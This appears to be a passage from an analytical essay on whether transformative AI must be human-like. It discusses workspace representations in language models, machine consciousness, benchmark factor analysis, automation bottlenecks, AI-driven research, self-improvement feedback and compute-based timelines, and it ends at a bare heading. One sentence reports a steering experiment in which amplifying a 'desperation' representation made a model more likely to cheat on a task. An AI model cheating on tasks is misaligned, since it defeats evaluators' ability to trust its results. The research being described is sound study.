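According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly run separately and without our awareness, such as those that recognise faces or keep us upright. Some information enters a shared "workspace", where many of these processes can use it. For example, someone who notices smoke while cooking can say so, remember it, work out where it comes from and walk to the oven. The workspace holds only a little at a time, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

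Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by identifying which parts of a model's activity make it more likely to produce a given word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to separate concepts the model is generally ready to express in words from patterns that happen to affect one sentence. They call the resulting set of representations the J-space, after the Jacobian, the matrix that records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another.

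The researchers had selected these representations only because the model could put them into words, but found that it also used them to reason. When a model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space before the answer. The researchers also replaced "ant" with "spider" inside the model while it was working out how many legs the animal had, and the answer changed from 6 to 8.

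In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its J-space representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. The routine skill of writing Spanish evidently didn't depend on the representation the model used to answer questions about the passage's language. When the researchers suppressed the whole J-space, the model could still write fluently, but it struggled with problems that required several steps of internal reasoning.

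The J-space also has limited capacity. It becomes active about a third of the way through the model's layers and typically holds around 25 word-like representations at once. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory, but the figures aren't directly comparable because several of the model's representations may stand for one idea.

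In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that a workspace may be "a universal computational solution to the problem of flexible processing". They helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, so their opinion carries weight, but they also have a reason to welcome signs that the theory applies more widely. If they are right, a limited, widely shared workspace would be a candidate for F.

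The J-space differs from the brain's workspace in important ways. The brain's workspace relies on circulating signals to keep a thought active. A language model passes information through its layers once for each word it produces, although it can continue a line of thought by reading its earlier words. The J-space also shares all of its units with the model's other activity. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has many of the workspace's functions but only some of its architecture.

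In the same set of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some of the models' representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form a single system. The representations that help with arithmetic and those that help with fiction might have little in common except that both affect what the model says. They also point out that a method that looks for influential representations will naturally find ones with unusually wide influence.

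We think this is good evidence of similarity in function, but it doesn't establish a trend, because Gurnee and colleagues didn't track how the workspace changes as models become more capable. The models may also have inherited the similarity from their training text, which was written by people reasoning in words, and the method finds only what a model can put into words. Finding a similar workspace in a system like AlphaZero would be stronger evidence that intelligence needs one, but researchers would need a method that doesn't rely on language.

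### Intelligence and consciousness

The workspace began as a theory of consciousness, so the finding raises the question of whether powerful AI would have experiences, as we do. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) argue that general intelligence and consciousness may require much the same architecture. They accept that the two differ in principle, since a system could solve hard problems without feeling anything. But they point out that the features that theories of consciousness emphasise would also help a system cope with unfamiliar situations.

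An AI system that manages a warehouse may receive a shipment unlike any it has seen. It would handle the shipment better if it could recognise that the case is new, predict the result of each response, notice when its plan is failing and try another. To do this, it could use a model of the world, a model of itself and some way of monitoring its own thinking. Leading theories of consciousness include all three. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that animals may have become both intelligent and conscious because one kind of organisation served both.

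They add two findings about language models to the workspace result. Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of emotions that affect what a model does. For example, strengthening the one for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on a task. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found a core in the middle layers whose parts together carry more information than any one alone. This core is absent before training, and removing it harms performance more than removing a similar amount elsewhere. Researchers have found a comparable core in the human brain that breaks down under anaesthesia.

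Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the argument. First, a model trained on millions of stories about desperate people would represent desperation even if intelligence had no use for emotions. Second, scientists developed their signs of consciousness by studying humans, who are both conscious and intelligent, so some of those signs may be signs of intelligence instead. On one point, Chandaria and colleagues go further than the evidence they cite, when they describe information entering the J-space in an all-or-none way. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model given a blend of two country names settles on one of them in its middle layers, but they say it is unclear whether this matches the sudden, competitive "ignition" that researchers observe in brains.

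The main objection is that a functional signature of consciousness doesn't establish experience. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be in a state. The workspace findings are about access, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found by studying a language model's internals, but remain highly uncertain whether the models feel anything.

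Dehaene and Naccache reject the objection. They think that once scientists can explain in detail how a brain selects, shares and monitors information, nothing will be left to explain. They believe a machine with the right functions would be conscious, although they list things Claude lacks, including a body and a lasting memory of events. Someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue or circulating signals will reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

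Chandaria and colleagues assign a language model a 0.397 probability of being conscious on an optimistic reading of the evidence and 0.005 on a sceptical one. If they keep the optimistic reading but give more weight to theories about behaviour and computation, the probability rises to 0.793. They stress that these numbers illustrate how much the answer depends on assumptions and aren't measurements.

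The half of their argument about intelligence is the more secure one. A system that can monitor and redirect its own thinking will probably handle new situations better, whether or not it feels anything. But this ability may be helpful without being necessary, and language models already do in a single pass through their layers some of what the brain seems to do with circulating signals. An AI system could therefore perform the same function without our mechanism or our experience.

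### Abilities that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single score for each person that accounts for as much of the variation across all the tests as possible, often 40% to 50%. If AI systems show the same pattern, that might seem to be another way they resemble us.

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that the scores were positively correlated, with a strong general factor. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores on several standard benchmarks. Other studies have found more than one factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling,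 to describe the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI found a general factor and a second dimension, which it called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. Models scored highly on this dimension if they were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics.

These general factors may not mean the same thing as the human one. Developers usually increase a model's size, data and training together, so in a study that includes both tiny and enormous models, the larger ones will tend to score higher on almost every test. That alone could produce a general factor. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the factor may reflect achievement, meaning what the models have learned, more than intelligence.

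A general factor also doesn't mean a model is equally good at every task. Suppose three models take a mathematics test and a test of reading clocks in pictures.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading clocks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Medium | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Large | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

The two scores are perfectly correlated, so one number per model would account for both. But the largest model has the most uneven abilities, and few people who score 90% in mathematics would fail to read most clocks. A weakness that all models share can be even harder to see. If every model scores zero on storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, the scores don't vary and the analysis can't use them.

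We think factor analyses are useful for predicting how a new model will do on a familiar kind of test, but are weak evidence that its abilities are related to each other as human abilities are. A high general score is a fairly good reason to expect a person to be competent at an untested job, but a less reliable one for an AI system, because the job may require an ability that no model in the study had.

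### Likeness in behaviour, method and mechanism

The evidence that AI systems become more human-like as they improve is strongest for behaviour, especially where developers train them on human material. Larger vision networks make more human-like errors, and language models share many human expectations and biases. But studies of reading times suggest that this similarity can peak. Once a system is much better than people at predicting text, it must be predicting words that surprise people, so further improvement makes its behaviour less human-like.

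We know much less about whether AI systems' methods become more human-like, because few studies compare the steps that people and machines take as the machines improve. In the cases we have, the methods mostly differ. AlphaZero shares some human chess concepts but searches far more positions than people do, and language models add numbers in a way that schools don't teach. Asking a model how it works doesn't help much. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier research by Anthropic in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with what it had done. They point out that people also invent explanations for their own choices, so the model may be more human-like in how it explains its arithmetic than in how it adds.

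Results on whether the mechanisms inside AI systems become more human-like depend on how closely we look. Capable networks represent the same things as similar, and may, like us, have a limited workspace. At a finer level, their ability to predict brain activity seems to level off or fall as they improve, unless researchers choose training meant to make them more human-like. This is roughly what we would expect if capable systems share a few abstract features but implement them differently.

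These results are evidence against the strong form of the task claim, that machines can learn to do human work only in human-like ways. Machines have kept improving at that work after they stopped becoming more human-like. A defender of the claim can reply that human likeness will matter for the tasks machines still can't do, but that reply is reasonable only if transforming society depends on those tasks.

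## Whether economic transformation needs AI to do every human task

AI systems still fail at some work that people find easy. Whether those failures hinder transformative AI depends on which tasks it has to do, and the first premise of the task claim covers only "certain tasks that humans now do".

One view is that AI must do all or nearly all human tasks, because whatever it can't do will hold back everything else. Another is that a few key tasks would be enough, especially research, because AI that could do research might invent whatever the rest of the economy needs, including better AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, suggested in 2019 that many separate systems could do the tasks between them, a model he called comprehensive AI services. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating documents or designing circuits, and some would develop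 new services. AI as a whole could then have very broad abilities without any single system having them all.

Drexler's model describes how AI services could cover economic tasks, and it is compatible with transformation requiring AI to do all human tasks or only some of them. Each service needs a good method only for its own job, so it is harder to argue that any of them must resemble a whole person. Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to favour such specialised systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who allow collections of narrow systems to count as transformative, set their threshold at half of economically useful work.

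The model is weakest where services have to be combined. Someone has to choose among them, notice when one service's output isn't what the next one needs, and deal with requests that fit none of them. If only people can do this work, their speed will limit how much the services can produce together.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a workshop makes a product in ten one-hour steps, one after another. If machines make nine of the steps instantaneous, the product takes one hour instead of ten, so output can rise tenfold. Improving those machines won't raise it further. But if the people who used to do those nine steps can all help with the tenth and finish it in six minutes, output rises a hundredfold.

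Economists generalise this with a formula for combining tasks:

Y = [ Σ wᵢ × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

- Y is total output.
- yᵢ is how much of task i gets done.
- wᵢ is the weight of task i, and the weights add up to 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make output unlimited. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit the total. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

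Y = 1 / Σ (wᵢ / yᵢ)

If ten tasks each have a weight of 0.1 and one unit of each is done, Y is 1. If nine tasks become unlimited, their terms shrink to zero, leaving only the tenth, so Y = 1 / (0.1/1) = 10. If all the labour then moves to the tenth task, ten times as much of it gets done, and Y = 1 / (0.1/10) = 100.

More generally, if a share a of the tasks becomes unlimited, output rises by these factors:

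labour in the other tasks unchanged: (1 / (1 − a))^(σ/(1−σ))

all labour moved to the other tasks: (1 / (1 − a))^(1/(1−σ))

Both expressions come from the model in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, where the main value of σ is 0.3. The table shows the results for σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, labour unchanged | σ = 0.5, labour moved | σ = 0.3, labour unchanged | σ = 0.3, labour moved |
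|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

These are upper limits, because no real machine has unlimited output. Automating the last 1% of tasks would remove the limit that unautomated tasks place on output. Speeding up a task also raises output more when fewer other tasks still take time. In the workshop, halving the time for one step at the start saves half an hour out of ten, which raises output by about 5%. Once the other nine steps are instantaneous, the same change doubles output.

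The table also gives us reason to doubt definitions of transformative AI based on a share of human work. If σ is 0.5 and AI replaced people in exactly half of all tasks, output would at most double or quadruple, which might not compare with the industrial revolution. A tenfold rise within a few decades surely would. We therefore think "nearly all tasks" is closer to the truth than "half", but "all" is too strong.

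The gains from automation depend as much on whether workers can switch tasks as on whether AI can do the last few tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 27 if all workers can switch to the remaining tasks, and by less than three if none can. An accountant who loses her job to software might be able to work as an electrician, but only after a few years of training, so some of the gains could arrive well after the automation.

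### What the growth models conclude

Everything in the table depends on σ, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti rely partly on studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for workers. These usually find values below 1, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit on σ. They also note that the share of business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power became far more plentiful. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper. We find this fairly persuasive for computers as used so far, but an AI that could take over whole jobs might not fit the pattern.

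With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise American output by only about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI doing half of all paid work, roughly the part that someone could do remotely on a computer. That work accounts for about a third of the economy, and with σ at 0.3, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by just under a fifth. This calculation assumes that the former office workers stay idle, and output would rise more if they found other jobs.

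Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread. In their model, machines help produce new ideas, the ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If machines improve as fast as they have across American business, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and economic output in the model becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

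In the slower simulation, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether AI can eventually do every task or about 3% stay permanently out of reach. Those tasks matter only once machines do nearly all the others. Until then, growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks they can do.

The historical estimates behind these simulations are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. But they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, Jones and Tonetti's lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their paper is also a preliminary draft.

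Other economists give more weight to the size of the gain than to how long growth lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, distinguish a one-time rise in output from a permanent increase in its growth rate. They conclude that the one-time rise would be very large if AI could cheaply do all but a small fraction of tasks, such as 10%, even with substantial bottlenecks. Someone who thinks a few tasks will always need humans can therefore still expect a transformation before growth eventually slows again.

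The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, disagrees with Jones mainly about speed. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because its author expects automation to happen much earlier.

Bottlenecks also attract investment, because anyone who automates a task that holds up the rest can expect to earn a great deal. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a case where machines improve at a task as data about it accumulates. If tasks substitute poorly for one another, capital flows towards those with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. On this account, a shortage of data about a task is a temporary obstacle. But the argument assumes that money can buy progress on the task, which someone who thinks the task needs a human-like approach might deny.

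AI could cause some kinds of harm without automating most tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, but damaging one link may be enough to break a chain. A criminal could attack the financial system with an AI that was superhuman only at software. Such an AI would be transformative if it did enough damage, even if it failed at most jobs.

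### Research as the decisive task

A growth model with a fixed list of tasks leaves out the possibility of getting around a bottleneck by making the task unnecessary. Jones and Tonetti mention sitting up with a confused dementia patient as work that people will probably still do for decades. A system that discovered how to prevent dementia would reduce the need for that work without learning to do it. This is the best reason to think that research could be decisive.

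But research has bottlenecks too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) recounts Benjamin Jones's 2025 argument that hard-to-improve steps in research will limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. As an example, Charles Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. A drug also has to go through trials in patients, which take time no matter how quickly it was designed.

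AI research itself has fewer physical steps than most research, and its developers are already using AI to do it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* published figures on its own work:

- Its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.
- The typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
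- In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that a model called Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.
- Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

These figures measure different things, and none measures the share of research that AI does by itself. Anthropic says that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity and that the true effect in March was probably somewhat smaller than the poll suggests. Code also has to be reviewed, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint. If engineers had spent half their time writing code and half deciding what to write and checking it, cutting the writing time to zero would at most double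 their output.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can direct research. It gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, whereas two researchers had earlier closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't work as well on full-sized models.

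In another test, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. Doing better than the researcher is a much easier standard than it sounds, because the researcher had chosen badly at these moments.

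Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end, which researchers often call taste. Someone who thinks taste requires a human-like mind could rest the task claim mainly on it, but Anthropic suggests it may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. Neither side has strong evidence yet. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI with mediocre taste could still speed up the field a great deal.

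Anthropic collected nearly all of this evidence itself, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report about models up to Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned the report's survey evidence, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought the report had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. In that case, research could be decisive even while people still do part of it.

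### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If better AI speeds up AI research, the research should produce still better AI. People call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out that they use the term for very different things. Some mean any case where AI helps improve AI, which has existed for years. Anthropic means a system that can design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and says no such system exists yet.

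Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore ask a narrower question. They want to know whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens if:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

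The first factor compares how fast algorithms become more efficient with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes this factor about 1. The last factor measures how much AI improves when its algorithms become more efficient. They put it at about 6.5, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle factor must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

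For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If researchers' productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. For productivity to have risen by 15% per point, it would have had to increase more than ninefold.

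Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback probably isn't self-sustaining yet, although it seems to be getting stronger. We think this is reasonable, but the numbers are very rough. The fourfold gain is the staff estimate for Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues consider that estimate too high. The 16 points are for a different model. The recent figure could also be much higher than the average since February 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't find public data on how much developers spend on running AI for research, and ask them to publish it.

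*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In its model, this feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. So a transformation through AI research doesn't require such feedback if developers keep adding enough computing power and researchers.

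The more serious problem for the claim that research is decisive is that the feedback might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value across the economy. A system could keep improving at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and making code run faster, without getting much better at managing a hospital. The acceleration might also be brief. If one part of a program already runs at half its greatest possible speed, AI can at most double that speed.

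Other researchers expect the wider economy to reinforce the feedback. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In METR's note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

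We think research is the strongest candidate for a subset of tasks that AI could automate to transform the economy without doing all the others, but nobody has shown that automating it would be enough. For that to happen, AI research would have to produce broad abilities as well as narrow ones, or discoveries in other fields would have to make enough of the remaining tasks unnecessary. Neither requires AI to do research the way humans do, unless only human-like systems can acquire good enough research taste.

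### Work that might need a person

Even an AI system with excellent judgement might not be able to replace people in every job, because some tasks seem to require the worker to be like a human for reasons that have little to do with how hard the task is.

Customers sometimes want a human to do the task. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport among the tasks that people will probably keep. Chess programs have been better than the best players for decades, but people still follow human championships because they want to see what a person can do under pressure. Even a machine with a perfectly human-like mind wouldn't satisfy them. Such tasks need an actual human, so they don't support the idea that AI must become human-like to do them.

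With other services, it is less clear what the customer wants. Someone who phones a helpline late at night may want advice, a patient and friendly manner, or the knowledge that another person cares. Any accurate system can supply the advice, and one that seems human may be able to supply the manner. But only a person can supply the knowledge that someone cares, at least for callers who believe that machines don't care about anything. A company could hide that its helpline is a machine, but callers who found out would have reason to feel cheated.

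The law also assigns responsibility to people. *GATE* (2025), which models automation and growth, mentions that regulation could prevent the automation of tasks that lawyers and judges do. A judge has authority because the law gives it to her, and a surgeon can lose her licence or face a lawsuit. The law requires a human in these roles, no matter how the AI works or how human it seems. But legislators can change the law, and a company or its insurer can accept liability for a machine's mistakes, as manufacturers already do for many products.

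Until then, an engineer may have to sign off a bridge that AI has designed. As with the multiplication programs, the AI saves her much time only if she knows where it is likely to go wrong, so that she needn't recheck everything. Human-like mistakes would be easier for her to anticipate, but a reliable warning whenever the AI was unsure would also help, even if its mistakes were nothing like a person's. The need for trust is therefore a reason to make AI predictable, and making it human-like is one way to do that.

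Predicting people is the task most likely to need human-like thinking. Negotiators, teachers and managers have to anticipate what others will do, and people may do this partly by imagining themselves in someone else's position. A machine that worked as we do could do the same. But a machine could also learn from records of how people have behaved, much as a forecaster can predict a storm using a computer that contains no wind or rain. Any system that predicts people well needs information about what they want, believe and notice, so the content of its knowledge will resemble ours. It doesn't need to have those wants itself or reason in the same order as we do.

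However, the records may not be good enough, because they show what people said and did more fully than what they felt. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that language models' spontaneous associations with abstract words differ a good deal from people's. A negotiator who doesn't notice that the other side is embarrassed may lose the deal. We don't know whether more data would close such gaps or whether a system would need something closer to human emotions. A defender of the task claim could reasonably focus on this question, since much paid work involves other people.

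Suppose 5% of tasks, by their share of total cost, always need a human, and AI can do an unlimited amount of everything else. With σ at 0.5, output could still rise 20-fold if the number of people doing those tasks stayed the same, and 400-fold if everyone moved into them. With σ at 0.3, the figures are about 3.6 and 72. Many of these tasks provide things people enjoy for their own sake, such as sport, and a shortage of footballers doesn't stop anyone from making steel or medicine. A growth model that treats every task as essential to total output can overstate the effect of such a shortage. A shortage of judges or safety inspectors would limit other production, because a factory that can't get a permit can't produce anything.

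## What each claim implies for timelines

A view on whether transformative AI must be human-like does not by itself imply a timeline, though people often infer one from it. Those who think it must be human-like may conclude that it is a long way off, because today's systems plainly aren't. But needing a human-like feature will delay transformative AI only if present systems lack that feature and developers won't get it by carrying on as they are. Those who think likeness doesn't matter may conclude that transformative AI is close, but it could still depend on an idea that nobody has had yet.

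### A model with invented numbers

Suppose we want the probability P that transformative AI will arrive by some date, such as the end of 2040. A simple model is:

P = (1 − p)a + p[qa + (1 − q)b]

- p is the chance that transformative AI needs a feature that present systems lack.
- q is the chance that continued development supplies the feature, if AI needs it. Continued development means more training, larger models and ordinary engineering.
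- a is the chance of arrival by the date if nobody has to make a separate breakthrough.
- b is the chance of arrival by the date if somebody does.

The table shows three positions, all with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1. We invented every input.

| Position | p | q | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure whether a needed feature is missing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 45% |
| Confident that one is missing, and doubtful that training will supply it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 19.5% |
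| Confident that one is missing, and hopeful that training will supply it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 51% |

Someone who is 90% sure that today's systems lack something essential can therefore expect transformative AI sooner than someone who thinks it's a coin toss. We can see why by rearranging the formula:

P = a − p(1 − q)(a − b)

The missing feature lowers the chance that transformative AI arrives in time by p(1 − q)(a − b). Here p(1 − q) is the chance that AI needs the feature and continued development won't supply it, and a − b is how much the need for a breakthrough lowers the chance of arriving in time.

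The date also matters, because a later date gives researchers more time to make a breakthrough. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.7 for 2070, the unsure position gives 84% and the doubtful one gives about 74%. The gap between them is 10 points, compared with 25 for 2040, although neither position's view of what AI needs has changed.

The model includes only one missing feature, but there may be several. Hassabis named four gaps in current systems. If each independently had a 10% chance of needing its own breakthrough, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The chances probably aren't independent, since a good long-term memory might also help a system learn on the job. Still, a longer list of required features makes a delay more likely.

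We can't infer p from the task claim until we know what present systems have. If AI must plan with a world model, as LeCun thinks, but language models already contain a good enough one, the claim is true and p is low. A defender of the task claim who predicts a long timeline also has to argue that q is low, and rapid progress on the ARC puzzles has made that harder.

The universal-features claim can make a forecast earlier or later. If every capable being needs some feature, then training that rewards capability also favors that feature, even if nobody knows what it is. AlphaZero came to represent the safety of the king without anyone teaching it to, and evidence like this would justify a high q. But training can only produce features that it rewards and that the design allows. If every capable being must keep learning throughout its life, a developer who fixes a model's parameters after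 training may never get that feature by making the model larger.

On the dissimilarity view, AI doesn't have to copy us, so p should be lower. It needn't be zero, because there could be undiscovered ideas that have nothing to do with human minds. The view also makes it harder to estimate a. Suppose someone thinks a transformative system is equally likely to be cheap to build, in which case a is 0.9, or expensive, in which case a is 0.3. Their average is 0.6, but one good piece of evidence about cost would move it a long way. Someone who thinks AI must work roughly as the brain does can at least look at the brain to see how much computation that takes.

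### The brain as a guide to cost

Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on that comparison in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. Her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train a network as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. Karnofsky published a plain summary the following year.

The method starts with an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. It then assumes that a transformative model would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient. The computation needed for training depends on that size and on how long each attempt at the task takes. A million attempts take less than 12 days if each lasts a second, but 114 years if each lasts an hour. Reviewers argued most about task length, because many long tasks break into short ones. A model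 that has learned to write a good next sentence may be able to write an essay without practising on whole essays.

Karnofsky estimated that training a model on tasks that take days or months of thought would cost around a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices. He thought AI companies might eventually be able to spend a trillion dollars. To reach that level, the cost would have to fall by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings. If it halved every 18 months, a rate we chose for illustration, that would take 30 years, until about 2051. Cotra's full calculation combined many such estimates and gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

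This assumes that the network's computing needs are comparable to the brain's and that training will find a working method once there is enough computation, but not that the network thinks as we do. In our model, these assumptions mean setting q close to 1. Karnofsky recognised that many people would object that human brains reason in ways that current methods can't match. He replied that needing breakthroughs would make the forecast too early only if researchers couldn't achieve them in several decades, even with a great deal of money and talent flowing into the field. This argument supports a fairly high b for distant dates, but gives much less support for a high b over the next two years.

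Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when a computer will run on 20 watts. He also pointed out that Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

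One of Cotra's own comparisons shows the difficulty, though Cotra gave it little weight. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, or about a billion seconds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as many to train GPT-4, which still fell well short of an educated adult, so matching the brain's computation wasn't enough. A defender of the task claim could say that people learn by a better method, and Yudkowsky could say that the two quantities were never comparable.

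We think Yudkowsky is right that the brain can't give us a most likely date, but it may still help us estimate a latest one. If training a brain-sized network by trial and error would work, developers will use that much compute only if they find no method that needs less, so any alternative can only bring the date forward. Karnofsky made a similar point in a follow-up, describing biological anchors in its title as "about bounding, not pinpointing" timelines. But this limit holds only if training by trial and error would work, which people who expect a missing ingredient deny.

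Errors in estimating cost also matter less than they seem to. In our illustration, the cost keeps halving, so a tenfold error moves the date by five years and a thousandfold error by 15. The delay from a missing idea is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much each year of research reduces the remaining difficulty.

### Evolution as a search

Cotra also considered a comparison that assumes less about the brain. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, so a developer with enough computing power might do the same by imitating that process. This would take roughly as many computations as all animals have ever performed, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹. That is 10¹⁷ times the figure for one human lifetime, which adds about 85 years if the cost of computation halves every 18 months. Karnofsky considers the evolutionary figure very conservative because machine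 learning makes much faster progress than natural selection.

The argument supports a high q. If evolution, a blind search for whatever survives and reproduces, found every feature intelligence needs, then a search that rewards intelligence directly might find them too. The argument doesn't imply that the resulting intelligence would be human-like.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined its main weakness in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* As we saw with Lineweaver, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. If it evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand, a developer rerunning evolution would expect to need about a thousand attempts. That adds ten halvings, or 15 years, to our illustration. If it evolves on one in a billion billion, it adds about 90 years.

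How much this selection effect matters depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which there are more observers. There are more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so our existence is evidence that it does, which offsets the selection effect. Many philosophers reject this assumption, partly because it so strongly favours universes with many observers. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, our existence is much weaker evidence, and we have to rely on other evidence, such as the problem-solving of crows and octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a weaker, probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument survives.

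To copy evolution's search, a developer would need both enough computers and a simulation rich enough to test agents constantly, as the world tested animals. If the simulation left out whatever made long-term planning or social understanding useful, the search might never find those abilities. Unlike evolution, though, developers can start with networks that have already learned a great deal from human writing.

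### How METR measures task length

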